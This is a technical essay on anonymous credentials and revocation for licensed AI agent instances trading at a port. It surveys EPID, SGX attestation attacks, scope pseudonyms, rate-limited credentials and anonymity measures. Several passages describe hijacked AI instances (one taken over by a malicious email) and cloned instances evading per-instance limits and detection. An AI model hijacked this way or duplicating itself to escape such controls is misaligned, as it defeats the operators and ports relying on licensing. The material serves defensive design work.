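The choice of R also determines who can block a stolen key. If a thief publishes x, any verifier can compute R^x and compare it with the tags it receives. If the thief keeps x private and R is random, nobody can block the key. With a fixed R, a verifier can refuse the tag, but warning other verifiers doesn't help, because the same chip shows each of them a different tag. Brickell and Li (2007) point out in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that even an issuer that later learns a chip was compromised can't block its key, because the issuer knows which chip it admitted but not the chip's x.

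The scheme also took years to get right. Smyth, Ryan and Chen found and repaired a weakness in the original version that an attacker could exploit just by listening (*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*). In 2017, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues were still proposing fixes to the next generation of TPMs (*One TPM to Bind Them All*).

### Groups and joining in EPID

Brickell and Li, both at Intel, wanted to revoke a chip without knowing its key and without an opener. They objected that an opener can trace any signature at any time without the signer's knowledge. In their scheme, EPID, an owner whose chip is not on a revocation list can be sure that nobody, including the issuer, can trace it.

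An EPID group consists of all the chips whose signatures a verifier can check with one public key. For years the only issuer was a subsidiary of Intel. It could generate keys in bulk for manufacturers to fuse into their devices, in which case it held those chips' secrets at least briefly. A chip could also join a group through a protocol that kept its secret x from the issuer.

A chip joins in almost the same way that an instance gets a BBS credential by blind issuance, but the issuer also adds its own blinding number, and the result is a longer BBS+ signature. Brickell and Li published this version of the protocol in 2010, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*. By replacing RSA arithmetic with pairings, they cut a signature from 2,800 bytes to 257, not counting any proofs about revocation.

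To keep software imitations of its processors out of the SGX groups, Intel gave each processor a secret at the factory and kept a copy. An Intel-signed enclave used that secret when the processor joined a group. In *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, a Black Hat security conference paper, Swami (2017) objected that the enclave also sent Intel a permanent identifier, so the chip was not anonymous while joining. The harm would come from matching the chip to its later signatures. Identifying it at joining matters less, and the issuer in the freight scheme also learns which chip it is admitting.

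Swami also found that, during the join, the enclave uploaded an encrypted backup of x to Intel. The encryption key depended partly on another secret in the chip, which Intel said it did not retain. Outsiders could not check this, so Swami advised them to assume that Intel knew every x. If it did, Intel could test any signature against every chip. A certifier examining the freight firms' enclave program should therefore look for backups as well as functions that export the key.

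### The revocation lists

With the software kit that Intel published for EPID, verifiers obtained three lists from the issuer and could also keep a blacklist of their own, according to Intel's *Glossary*. The table shows the issuer's lists. (In 2007 Brickell and Li had proposed a different third list, based on tags that the issuer recorded when chips joined.)

| List | What it contains | Extra work per entry | Who is shut out |
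|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | Leaked values of x | One exponentiation for the verifier | The chip with that key |
| Signatures | R and K from suspect signatures | Two or three exponentiations for the signer, one or two for the verifier | The chip that made the signature |
| Groups | Whole groups | Almost none | Every member, honest or not |

A chip on the private-key list also loses anonymity for its past signatures, because anyone can test their tags against the published x. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty. The group list is quick to check, but it revokes every chip in a group at once. Smaller groups would limit how many chips are revoked together, but they would also shrink the anonymity set, because each signature comes with its group's identifier.

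The signature list was EPID's main innovation. Brickell and Li give the example of a thief who extracts a chip's EPID key and uses it to obtain a key for decrypting films. The thief then distributes copying software that contains only the film key. Investigators can work out which EPID signature the thief used to get the film key, but they don't have the chip's secret x. They put the signature's R′ and K′ on the list, and every chip must then prove that it did not make that signature.

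The verifier can't do this check itself, because it would have to detect whether the same exponent connects the new pair, R and K, and the earlier pair, R′ and K′. The scheme's anonymity depends on that being infeasible. Only the chip knows its own exponent x, and it proves that x does not connect R′ and K′ as follows.

1. It picks a random number u and computes U = R′^u, V = K′^u and W = U^x.
2. It proves that U and V contain the same u, and that W contains the same x as its current tag K.
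3. The verifier checks the proof and checks that V and W differ.

If this chip had made the listed signature, K′ would equal R′^x, and V and W would be the same. In the toy arithmetic used earlier for BBS, numbers modulo 101 stand for group elements. Suppose the revoked chip's secret is 30 and the list contains R′ = 3 and K′ = 90. A chip with x = 20 picks u = 7 and gets U = 21, V = 24 and W = 16, so it passes because V and W differ. With the same u, the revoked chip would get W = 21 × 30, which is 24 modulo 101, the same as V.

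Each entry has its own R′ and an exponent that nobody else knows, so a proof for one entry doesn't cover the next. The signer must add a proof for every entry, so each revocation lengthens every honest member's later signatures. With the key sizes of 2007, an entry adds three group elements and a number, or 638 bytes. A list of 100 entries would add about 64 kilobytes to each signature. Batching the proofs saves some computation, but the total still grows in proportion to the list's length.

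Suppose the freight firms used this method with a list of 100 entries, and each exponentiation took a tenth of a millisecond. An instance would take 20 to 30 milliseconds longer to make each presentation, and the port would take 10 to 20 milliseconds longer to check it. At 167 checks a second, the port, which had needed only one processor core, would need two to four more.

The list can also grow faster than the number of bad members. As Swami notes, the revocation manager can't tell whether two suspect signatures came from the same chip, so it has to list both. If B's hijacked instance made forty bookings before anyone noticed, the list could gain forty entries.

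A malicious verifier could use such a list to break anonymity by adding yesterday's signature and checking whether today's caller can still answer. If the caller can't, both signatures came from the same chip. To prevent this, EPID's revocation manager signs the official list, and the chip checks that signature before it responds. In the freight scheme, someone other than the port would have to control the list.

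### What researchers found in use

In SGX attestation, an Intel-signed enclave on the machine signed the report with its EPID key. The machine sent the report to the service that wanted assurance, and the service forwarded it to Intel, which returned a signed verdict. EPID doesn't require this last step, since anyone with the group's public key can check a signature, and Intel's kit let others build their own verifiers. But Swami found that the SGX enclave encrypted every signature so that only Intel could read it. Each service therefore had to trust Intel's verdict, and Intel could see which service was asking and how often. The freight firms would face the same problem with keyed credentials if they sent every presentation to the issuer.

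Swami also claimed that SGX signatures were never unlinkable, because half of the text that determined R was always the service's identifier. This is probably an overstatement, since R and the tag still change every time if the other half is random, and only the service is identifiable. Later researchers describe both a linkable and an unlinkable working mode.

The unlinkable mode had a flaw, however. In 2018, *CacheQuote*, by Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, showed that Intel's program leaked the lengths of the random masks in its proofs through the processor's cache. With enough of these measurements, an attacker could calculate x and link all of a machine's attestations. Because of the encryption, only the attestation provider could exploit the leak, and at the time Intel was the only provider. But EPID was meant to protect users from the provider too. The messaging service Signal, for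 instance, used unlinkable attestation to hide from Intel which servers ran its contact-matching service.

The same year, in *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted complete attestation keys by exploiting the way processors execute instructions before checking whether the program may read the data. With a stolen key, they convinced a remote party that code running outside SGX, under their control, was a genuine enclave. Such an attack was unlikely to leave traces in ordinary log files.

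Intel issued fixes, but van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues (*SGAxe*, 2020) extracted a key from a fully updated machine. They forged a report in which the field for the program's hash contained the words "This enclave should not be trusted". Intel's service checked the signature and returned "OK".

### Why one leaked key does more damage

If a thief steals the key to an ordinary certificate, every fake machine shows the same certificate. Verifiers can notice it turning up in too many places, and the issuer can revoke it. With unlinkable signatures, verifiers can't tell that the fakes share a key, so a thousand fakes look like a thousand different group members. Van Schaik and colleagues note that a single EPID group contained millions of processors, so one stolen key cast doubt on all of them.

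They give the example of Town Crier, a system that used SGX to supply web data to blockchain contracts. To guard against a compromised machine, a contract could query several machines and accept the majority's answer. If it queries nine, an attacker needs the keys of five machines to control the result when signatures are linkable, but only one key when they are unlinkable, because the same key can sign all nine answers.

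The signature list helps only after somebody recognises a forgery, because until then nobody knows which signature to put on it. SGX's recommended default was the linkable mode, which limited the damage. The freight firms want the unlinkable mode as their default. In that mode, a thief with the key and credential of one of A's instances could run 500 unlicensed negotiators, and the port would see only 500 more calls from valid members.

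### Why Intel gave it up

Intel discontinued the EPID attestation service for SGX on April 2, 2025. It directed users to its own online attestation service, Tiber Trust Authority, or to a toolkit for attestation with ordinary ECDSA signatures. Intel said that many of the products that relied on EPID were past the end of their servicing lifetimes, and that it wanted to concentrate on more recent products, which supported only ECDSA attestation.

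These reasons explain the closure but not the earlier decision to leave EPID out of newer processors. One likely explanation is that the customers changed from laptop owners, who have good reason not to want every website to recognise their chip, to data centre owners, who often have no need to hide which server is answering. A data centre's own customers may prefer to know which server it is, and after the TEE.fail attack some projects accepted only individually listed processors. The key extractions may also have counted against EPID, because with separate certificates an issuer can cancel one chip without demanding proofs from all the others. Both explanations are inferences, and Intel's notice mentions neither.

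### How instances differ from chips

Because chips are hard to copy, a group can't have more working keys than the manufacturer has made chips, unless somebody breaks into one. But an operator can duplicate an AI instance, including its key and memory, in the time it takes to copy a file. *Protecting (Anonymous) Credentials with the Trusted Computing Group's Trusted Platform Modules V1.2* (Camenisch, 2004) raised the same problem with people's digital credentials and proposed using TPMs to protect them. An enclave can protect an instance's key in the same way. But one server can run many enclaves, so even with perfect hardware the number of chips does not limit the number of licensed instances.

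Revocation would also be far more common for AI instances than for chips. Brickell and Li accepted the extra computation that the signature list requires because they expected to revoke a chip only after a physical attack had extracted its key. Foreshadow and SGAxe, which needed only software, had already weakened that assumption. A stolen or resold chip can keep its key because it is still genuine, but an instance may have to lose its licence because a malicious email has hijacked it, its operator has broken the terms, or the certifier has found a fault in the model. However, a chip may keep its key for years, while an instance can renew its credential every day, so the issuer can let many bad credentials expire instead of listing them.

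The freight firms also have stronger reasons for secrecy than most data-centre owners, because a rival could profit from knowing their fleet sizes and customers. The port does not share that interest, and it would bear much of the loss from a stolen key. If the port insisted on SGX's default, in which each key shows a given verifier the same tag every time, it would notice 500 callers using one key. It could also link every honest instance's deals and count the instances each firm sends to it.

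## Counting instances and measuring the privacy that remains

SGX's default mode let a verifier count the chips behind the calls it received, but full unlinkability prevents this. The freight port sometimes needs to count instances. Suppose it waives a day's storage fees if five distinct licensed instances report that the terminal gate is blocked. It requires five because a single instance may be hijacked or mistaken.

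### One instance with five votes, one licence with 200 copies

One of B's instances can meet the port's condition alone by making five presentations, each with fresh blinding numbers and over a differently worded report. All five pass, and the port can't distinguish them from the reports of five instances, because a scheme that let it do so would fail the anonymity game. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

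Copying also causes problems outside votes. B could enrol one instance, copy its key and credential to 200 servers, and pay for only one licence. It could also lend a copy to a fourth firm, D, whose own model the certifier has rejected. If presentations name the firm, the port sends D's invoices to B, but that won't deter B if D pays it back. Keeping the key in an enclave makes copying harder, though TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to the server can bypass this protection.

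*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes the same problem in an online game. Players want to reveal only that they have a licence, and the game's owner wants to stop a million people from playing on one licence. The solutions differ in how much they reveal about honest members, and scope pseudonyms reveal the most.

### Scope pseudonyms

A scope pseudonym is the tag K = R^x from direct anonymous attestation, where x is the instance's secret and R is a hash of text naming the scope. The vote uses it as follows.

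1. The port announces a scope text with its own name and the number of the vote.
2. Each voting instance hashes the text to get R and computes K = R^x.
3. The instance extends its Schnorr-type proof to show that K contains the same x as its credential.
4. The port checks the proofs and counts the different values of K.

The proof already has a response for x, so the tag adds only one group element. A traceable presentation that reveals all three attributes grows from 464 to 512 bytes.

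In the toy arithmetic modulo 101, suppose the scope text hashes to R = 3. The instance with x = 20 gets the tag 60 however often it reports. The instance with x = 30 gets 90, so the port counts two voters. In the next vote R is 7, and the tags are 39 and 8. In a real group, the port can't match the new tags to the old ones.

An instance can't produce a second tag for the same scope, because the proof requires the x that the issuer signed. Copies of one instance share x, so B's 200 copies share one vote. Similarly, in a negotiation where the port invites bids for a slot and receives five tags, it knows that the bids come from five keys and can match each new offer to earlier ones from the same key, but it can't recognise those keys in the next auction.

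An instance with two credentials containing different secrets would still have two votes, so the issuer must accept only one x per instance, and the instance must keep that x when it renews its credential. If x changed at every daily renewal, an instance could report just before renewing and again just after. The opener's register holds the identifier I = G^x for every instance, so the issuer can check that a renewal request contains the old x.

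Adapting direct anonymous attestation to AI agents relies on linking as much as on the membership proof, but early security analyses neglected linking. In *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues found that the original security model placed no requirement on the linking test, so the same security proof would have held for a test that linked every signature, or none. They also describe an attack on linking in the deployed scheme, which is easy to fix, and define new security games that cover linking.

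The scope determines how much honest instances reveal. If the port used the text "port" for every deal, the tags would link all of an instance's deals, as SGX's default mode does. The instance's program should refuse any scope wider than one vote or one negotiation, and any scope it has already used for something else. The program can't add a random number to the text instead, because the port can compare tags only if all the voters use the same R.

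Five tags also don't guarantee five independent reports. B's 3,000 instances may all read the same faulty gate camera or follow the same instruction to report a blockage. The port could accept at most two reports from each firm, so five reports would have to come from all three. This would still give little protection against an error in the model itself, since all 10,000 instances run the same model.

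### A fixed number of uses per hour

Scope pseudonyms reveal copies only when the copies act in the same scope. If B's 200 copies each bargain in a separate negotiation, the port receives 200 unrelated tags. Widening the scope to all activity in an hour would expose the copies, but it would also link each honest instance's calls in that hour to one another.

Camenisch and colleagues instead give each member a fixed number of unlinkable uses per period and identify only members that exceed it. In the freight example, let the limit be 60 uses an hour. When an instance enrols, it receives a second secret, a seed s, which the issuer signs together with x without seeing either. For each use, the instance takes a counter between 0 and 59 that it has not yet used in that hour. It then computes two values:

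S = g^(1/(s + m)) and F = g^(1/(s + m′))

Here m encodes the hour and the counter with a 0 in front, and m′ encodes them with a 1 in front. The instance shows the port S, the serial number of this use, and keeps F secret. The port sends a random number v, and the instance answers with E = I × F^v, where I is its identifier in the opener's register. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it formed S and E correctly from the signed secrets and that the counter is between 0 and 59.

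To anyone without s, the serial numbers look like random group elements, so the port can't link two of them. Nor can it learn the identifier I from a single E, because F hides it. But a copy that uses the same counter in the same hour produces the same S and F. The port sends it a different random number, v′, and gets E′ = I × F^v′. Dividing E by E′ gives F^(v − v′), from which anyone can compute F and then I = E / F^v. The port can then look up I in the register and identify firm B as the offender without an opener.

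In a toy example with all arithmetic modulo 101, let the seed be 2 and the two inputs 1 and 4. Then S is 1/3, which is 34, and F is 1/6, which is 17. An instance with identifier 20 sends E = 20 + 3 × 17 = 71 for v = 3. Its copy sends 20 + 5 × 17 = 105, which is 4, for v = 5. The port subtracts 4 from 71 and gets 67, which must equal (3 − 5) × F, so F is 17. It then calculates the identifier as 71 − 3 × 17 = 20.

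Suppose B runs two copies of one instance and each makes 40 presentations in an hour. They need 80 serial numbers, but the licence has only 60, so at least 20 presentations must repeat an earlier number, even if the copies coordinate. Without coordination, there are 40 repeats if both start counting from 0, and about 27 if each picks its 40 counters at random. One repeat is enough to identify the instance.

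Two coordinated copies that make 30 presentations each would escape detection, because the scheme limits a licence's total use, not the number of copies. If an ordinary instance needs 12 presentations an hour, B could run five copies on each licence, so the certifier should set the limit close to what one instance needs. A low limit does not expose honest instances, because their software stops at the limit, here 60, and waits for the next hour. B's 200 copies would need 2,400 presentations an hour, and at least 2,340 of these would be repeats.

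The ports have to pool their records to catch copies that visit different ports. Together, 10,000 instances make at most 600,000 presentations an hour. Storing S, E and v takes 128 bytes per presentation, or up to about 77 megabytes an hour. The ports can delete the records once the hour is over and they have compared them.

An honest instance can repeat a serial number by accident. If A restores an instance from a copy saved twenty minutes earlier, the instance may reuse the counters from those twenty minutes. Camenisch and colleagues describe an extension that tolerates a set number of such glitches. The port still recognises every repeat and can refuse it, but it can identify an instance only if that instance exceeds the limit. The extra computation and storage grow with the number of glitches allowed.

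Everyone also has to agree on the time. An instance that could choose its own label for the current hour would gain another 60 uses. If the port gave one instance a label that nobody else had, the port could recognise that instance whenever it saw the label again. If a label from an earlier hour were reused, an honest instance would repeat its old serial numbers and identify itself. Camenisch and colleagues suggest that members check that their clock has not gone backwards since the last use and avoid the boundaries between periods.

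The scheme was practical even in 2006. Each presentation required the user to compute 35 multi-base exponentiations, or 13 if the limit was one use per period. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen allowed only one use per period and required 57 + 68k exponentiations to limit a cheat's chance of success to 1 in 2^k. Reducing that chance to about one in a trillion takes k = 40, which means 2,777 exponentiations.

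### Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials and Anonymous Credit Tokens

Two newer designs apply the same idea to web traffic. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, wants to limit AI agents without identifying their users. Many agents send requests from a small range of internet addresses and run the same software, so a site that blocks one attacker by address may block every honest user on the same platform. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) compares the two designs with the blind tokens that websites already use.

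The first is the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential, or ARC. The client has a secret x, and for each use it shows a tag T^(1/(x + i)), where i is a counter below the agreed limit and T is a hash of a context, such as the port's name and the date. The server stores the tags and refuses any it has seen. With a limit of 1, the counter is always 0, so the tag is constant within a context and works as a scope pseudonym. Overuse has milder consequences than in the 2006 scheme, because a repeated tag shows that two presentations came from the same credential but doesn't reveal whose it is.

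An instance can make many ARC presentations at once, as long as it gives each a different counter. It can also use one credential at several ports, because each port's name produces a different T. The limit then applies to each port separately.

The second design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), works more like a prepaid card. Schlesinger and Katz (2026) specify it in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* as follows.

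1. The issuer signs a token containing a number of credits and a random serial number that it can't see.
2. To spend, the client reveals the serial number and the amount, and proves that the hidden balance is large enough.
3. The issuer checks that the serial number is new and records it.
4. The issuer blindly signs a new token for the change, with a new hidden serial number.

The issuer can also return part of the payment. An instance with 100 credits might pay 30 to reserve a slot and get 10 back if it confirms early, which leaves it with 80. The port sees the 30 and the 10, but not the 100 or the 80.

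An instance must finish one ACT payment before it can start the next, because it needs the new token. This also restricts copying. If B copies an instance that holds a token, whichever copy spends first makes the other's token worthless. B would have to pass a single token between its copies, and they would all draw on the same credits. The port must check and record each serial number in one step, or two copies could spend the same token simultaneously on different servers. An honest instance that crashes before it receives its change would lose its remaining credits, so Schlesinger and Katz require clients to save their secrets before spending and issuers to keep each refund available for collection.

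The port can vary how many credits it deducts for a request. Cloudflare suggests deducting few for ordinary requests and more for suspicious ones, or not returning any unspent credits as a crude form of revocation. This restores some of the control the port lost when it could no longer recognise instances. If an unusual booking uses five credits and the daily allowance is 100, one instance can make only 20 such bookings a day, even though the port never learns that they came from the same instance.

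Cloudflare measured both schemes with a limit of 1,000 uses, alongside two kinds of single-use token, blind RSA and VOPRF. Anyone can check a blind RSA token with a public key. VOPRF tokens are faster, but only a holder of the issuer's secret key can check them.

| Measure | Blind RSA | VOPRF | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue 1,000 uses | 2.69 s | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
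| Messages to issue 1,000 uses | 512 kB | 64 kB | 672 bytes | 317 bytes |
| Client time per presentation | Negligible | Negligible | 0.74 ms | 2.25 ms, including the change |
| Server time per presentation | 0.04 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Message per presentation | 300 bytes | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes, and 141 back |
| Total server time for 1,000 uses | 2.73 s | 0.16 s | 0.74 s | 1.79 s |
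| Parallel use | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the limit | No |

Both credentials take far less time to issue than a batch of tokens, but more time to check. Cloudflare concludes that tokens still need less server time overall. Its figures support this for VOPRF tokens but not for Blind RSA, which needs about four times as much server time as ARC. Either credential would be fast enough for the port. At 167 presentations a second, checking would take about an eighth of one processor core with ARC and less than a third with ACT.

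The figure of 288 bytes for ARC is out of date. The version that Cloudflare measured had no proof that a hidden counter was below the limit, so the server had to see the counter. A visible counter leaks information, since a presentation numbered 900 can only come from a very busy client. The last draft of *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) hides the counter and adds the missing proof. By its formula, a presentation takes 1,647 bytes with a limit of 1,000 and 1,131 bytes with a limit of 60, so ARC has largely lost its advantage over ACT in message size.

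Neither design is close to becoming a standard. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group, which standardises anonymous tokens for the web, stopped work on ARC in July 2026. According to the status page of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not find an attractive version that stays unlinkable against quantum computers. A quantum computer that calculates discrete logarithms could recover x + i from any stored ARC tag and link tags from the same credential by their neighbouring values. The same attack works on scope pseudonyms and on the 2006 serial numbers. Adding any of these to a BBS presentation therefore reduces its long-term privacy.

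Slides from a May meeting, published by the IETF (2026), describe a variant of ARC that would avoid this problem. Its computation grows linearly with the limit rather than logarithmically, so it does not suit high limits. *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme based on lattice problems, which researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Each verifier sets its own limit, and anyone can identify a member that exceeds it, but the limit covers all of a member's uses and does not reset every hour.

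ACT has no such weakness, because its serial numbers are random and contain nothing to recover. But its February 2026 draft was due to lapse in August, as was the companion draft for web use, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Meunier, 2026). In May, Schlesinger (2026) announced that a group of designers was drafting a broader architecture for anonymous tokens to discuss at the IETF meeting in Vienna.

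The freight firms have a further difficulty, because in both designs the verifier needs the issuer's secret key. ACT's designers are working on a version that anyone can check. Until it is ready, the port could issue its own ARC credentials or ACT credits in return for one BBS presentation a day, as with the blind tokens suggested earlier. That presentation would need a scope pseudonym for the port and date, so that an instance can't draw two allowances on the same day. If the presentation also named the firm, the port could count each firm's active instances exactly, but without the name it would not know whom to invoice later.

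The 2006 serial numbers fit the firms' needs better. Camenisch and colleagues note that their scheme also works with pairing-based signatures, so an instance could attach a serial number to its BBS presentation. With a limit of 60, this would add a little over a kilobyte to the presentation. The port could check the serial number with public information and would still see the firm's name. It would learn only a lower bound on the fleet's size. For example, a firm that makes 6,000 presentations in an hour must have at least 100 licences. The combination would need its own security analysis.

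### How much anonymity is left

A convenient measure of anonymity is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out the member. If N members are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of N, in bits. A presentation that reveals only a valid licence leaves 10,000 candidates, or 13.3 bits. Also naming the firm reduces this by an amount that depends on the firm.

| What the port knows | Candidates | Bits left | Bits lost |
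|---|---|---|---|
| A valid licence | 10,000 | 13.3 | 0 |
| The firm is A | 6,000 | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| The firm is B | 3,000 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| The firm is C | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If every instance is equally active, the average loss is 1.3 bits, but C's instances lose 3.3. A designer who quotes only the average hides the smallest operator's loss. A newcomer with ten instances would have 3.3 bits of privacy left and might reasonably ask to share a billing name with another firm.

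These figures assume that all of a firm's instances are equally likely to call. Suppose instead that 50 of C's 1,000 instances handle port business and make 90% of its calls, while the other 950 make the remaining 10%. Each of the 50 then makes 1.8% of the calls, and each of the others about 0.01%. The measure for an uneven set is the average of the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, weighted by p, where p is each member's share of the calls. Here it is 6.5 bits, the same as if C had 93 equally active instances. Someone who gets a single guess at the caller can be right 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all 1,000 were equally active.

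Published definitions can hide this effect. Yun and colleagues define the anonymity set for an ARC presentation as all presentations made with credentials from the same server key, and for the tag they include only those in the same context. If a single instance made all 100 presentations in a context, this measure would give 100, although only one member could have made them. Operators should count members rather than presentations, separately for each context.

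Timing can narrow down which instance is calling, even if the cryptography is sound. Suppose the 10,000 instances each renew their credentials once a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, or about seven a minute. If an instance always presents its credential within a minute of renewing it, the issuer and the port can compare the times of renewal and presentation and narrow the caller down to about seven candidates, which leaves 2.8 bits of anonymity. Instances can avoid this by renewing well before they need the credential, or by all renewing at the same hour.

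**Network address.** If firm A calls from its own range of addresses, the port can identify the firm even when the proof hides it. If 40 instances share one outgoing address, at most 5.3 bits of anonymity remain. A large hosting company's shared addresses hide more because many agents use them, which also makes it hard for Cloudflare to block individual agents. The hosting company can still see which server made each call.

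**Rare attributes.** Disclosing an attribute that a fraction p of the members share reveals log2(1/p) bits. The older model version, dangerous-goods licence and exact expiry date from the earlier example add up to 14.9 bits, more than the 13.3 available. Bits can be added this way only if the attributes are independent. If all the dangerous-goods licences belonged to firm C, disclosing the firm as well as the licence would reveal nothing new.

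Extra data in a scheme can also act as an attribute. Every ACT token has a context value that the client shows at each payment, and the token returned as change keeps the same value. An issuer that gave each client a different value could link all of a client's payments. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require deployments that need full unlinkability to use one value for everyone in the same service or epoch. The amount spent is also visible, so an instance that regularly pays 37 credits is easy to recognise.

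An instance's behaviour can identify it even without a tag. All 10,000 instances run the same weights, so their style is more uniform than that of 10,000 human negotiators, but their prompts, memories and customers differ. If one instance always opens 7% below the asking price, raises its offer in steps of €250, and requests space for refrigerated containers every Tuesday, the port can recognise it. Language models may make such patterns easier to find. A July privacy session at the IETF (2026) included a talk on using these models to de-anonymise people online at large scale. Firms can reduce the risk by negotiating through a form with fixed fields and rounded prices instead of free text. They can also vary their opening offers at random, which may cost them some money.

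### An intersection attack

Small leaks become serious when an observer can combine them over time. Suppose one of C's instances works for a fruit importer and books a refrigerated slot several times a month. The bookings all mention the same supply contract, so the port knows they probably come from one instance. The port also obtains the issuer's renewal log, which lists the instances that renewed their credentials each day. Instances renew only on days they work, and 40% of C's instances work on any given day.

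The instance that made the bookings must appear in the log on every booking day. Each of the other 999 has a 40% chance of appearing on any one day, so the expected number that appear on all n booking days is 999 × 0.4^n.

| Booking days observed | Other instances still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 160 |
| 4 | 26 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.7 |

Each booking reveals about 1.3 bits of identifying information, so C's 10 bits of anonymity are used up after seven or eight bookings. After eight, there is a 52% chance that the true instance is the only candidate left. The port never breaks a proof or cryptographically links two presentations.

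The calculation assumes that each instance's working days are independent of the others'. If the same 400 instances worked every weekday, the attack could not narrow the candidates below 400. The attack would go faster if the log listed the hours in which each instance was active, because fewer instances would appear in each entry.

C can defeat this version by having all 1,000 instances renew every day, whether or not they have work. Every list is then the same, so comparing them reveals nothing. The issuer signs 600 more credentials a day for C, which takes well under a minute of processor time. C could also move the importer's account to a different instance every few days, so no single instance appears on all the booking days. But each new instance would need the importer's files and instructions, and the port could still track the importer itself by the contract number.

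## Revoking an instance, an operator or the model

Instances renew their credentials regularly so that the issuer can refuse any instance that should no longer have a licence, but the issuer has to know which instance to refuse. When B's hijacked instance reserves slots that nobody uses, the port's proof could have come from any of B's 3,000 instances, so nobody can tell which one to revoke.

### Four reasons to revoke

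| What happened | What has to stop | What should carry on | Who can point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copied an instance's key | Every use of that key | The instance, with a new key | Its operator, if it notices |
| One instance misbehaves | That instance | The operator's other instances | The port has a presentation but no name |
| An operator loses its licence | All its instances | The other firms' instances | The certifier |
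| The certifier withdraws the model's certification | All 10,000 instances | Nothing that runs the model | Everyone |

If someone steals an instance's secret x, the instance can enrol again with a new one, and its earlier deals should stay private because it has done nothing wrong. If someone hijacks the instance, B and the port may want to expose its recent deals, which would help them find the other bad bookings.

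*An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials* (Plasencia and Watanabe) distinguishes revoking a credential for everyone from one verifier's decision to stop accepting its holder. If the port only wants to stop dealing with a caller, it can refuse that caller's scope pseudonym without revoking the licence. The instance can still deal with other ports, which is reasonable after a dispute over late payment but dangerous after a hijacking.

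### Finding the member

Someone has to name an instance before it can be revoked by identity. The issuer can prepare by signing one more hidden attribute, a random number r called a revocation handle, and recording r in the register next to the instance's identifier I. When the port complains, the opener recovers I from the presentation and looks up r. B could also find the instance in its own logs, but it may be slow to look for a fault it will have to pay for.

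Revoking a signer by one of its past signatures, as EPID's signature list does, doesn't require identifying the signer. This suits firms that refuse to have an opener, but each entry on the list slows down every honest member.

The issuer can also refuse to renew an instance's credential. The instance shows I to the issuer at renewal, but never to the port. Short-lived credentials therefore replace the revocation list, but the opener is still needed to tell the issuer which I to refuse.

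### Short epochs

An epoch is a fixed period after which credentials lapse. With epochs of ten minutes, renewal works as follows.

1. The issuer keeps each instance's commitment C and its attributes from enrolment.
2. Before each epoch begins, the issuer replaces the expiry date with the new epoch's number and signs again for every instance in good standing.
3. The instance fetches its new signature (A, e) and discards the old one.
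4. The port accepts only presentations that show the current epoch.

Renewing 10,000 credentials every ten minutes requires 16.7 signatures a second. If each takes 1.35 milliseconds, the time Cloudflare measured for issuing an ARC credential, renewal uses a little over 2% of one processor core. An instance that loses its licence at a random moment keeps a valid credential for five more minutes on average, and ten at most. The last column of the table assumes an instance takes one action a second.

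| Epoch | Signatures per second | Share of one core | Average time left after revocation | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.12 | 0.02% | 12 hours | 43,200 |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 0.4% | 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 | 2.3% | 5 minutes | 300 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 23% | 30 seconds | 30 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 135% | 5 seconds | 5 |

An instance that acts ten times a second would take 3,000 actions in five minutes. If every binding action needs a presentation, the hourly limit of 60 presentations described earlier would stop it much sooner. Even so, 60 bookings at €40,000 each come to €2.4 million.

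Frequent renewal slightly weakens the issuer's key. The issuer would make 1.44 million signatures a day, or about 526 million a year. The square-root rule for attacks on BBS keys implies that somebody who collected a year's signatures could reduce the work of an attack by about 14 bits, compared with 11 for daily renewal. To get back to 11 bits, the issuer would have to change its key every two or three days.

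The instance has to update its credential every ten minutes, but the port needs only the issuer's public key and a correct clock. A port that has been offline for a week can therefore check a presentation as reliably as any other port. An instance that misses a renewal can't trade until it reconnects, and if the issuer is offline for more than ten minutes, all 10,000 instances stop trading. The ports could also accept credentials from the previous epoch. This would give the issuer ten minutes to recover, but it would raise the average time a revoked instance can keep trading from five minutes to fifteen.

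*Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2002) objects that reissuing certificates daily takes a lot of communication and computation, and that nobody can revoke a member between renewals. The communication and computation matter little for 10,000 instances on servers with good connections. Revocation still has to wait for the next renewal, but the wait is now minutes rather than a day.

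The issuer also learns from renewal requests which instances are active. To prevent this, it can sign for every instance without waiting for requests and send each firm all of its new signatures in one file. Each signature is 80 bytes, so firm C receives an 80-kilobyte file every ten minutes. A thief who intercepts the file can't use it, because a presentation also requires x and b.

### Why plain status lists break unlinkability

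Most credential systems for people publish revocations in a status list, a string with one bit for each credential. Each credential contains its position in the list, and the issuer changes the bit at that position to revoke the credential. Germany's interior ministry, BMI, says a list for a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes, so the freight firms' list would take 1,250 bytes.

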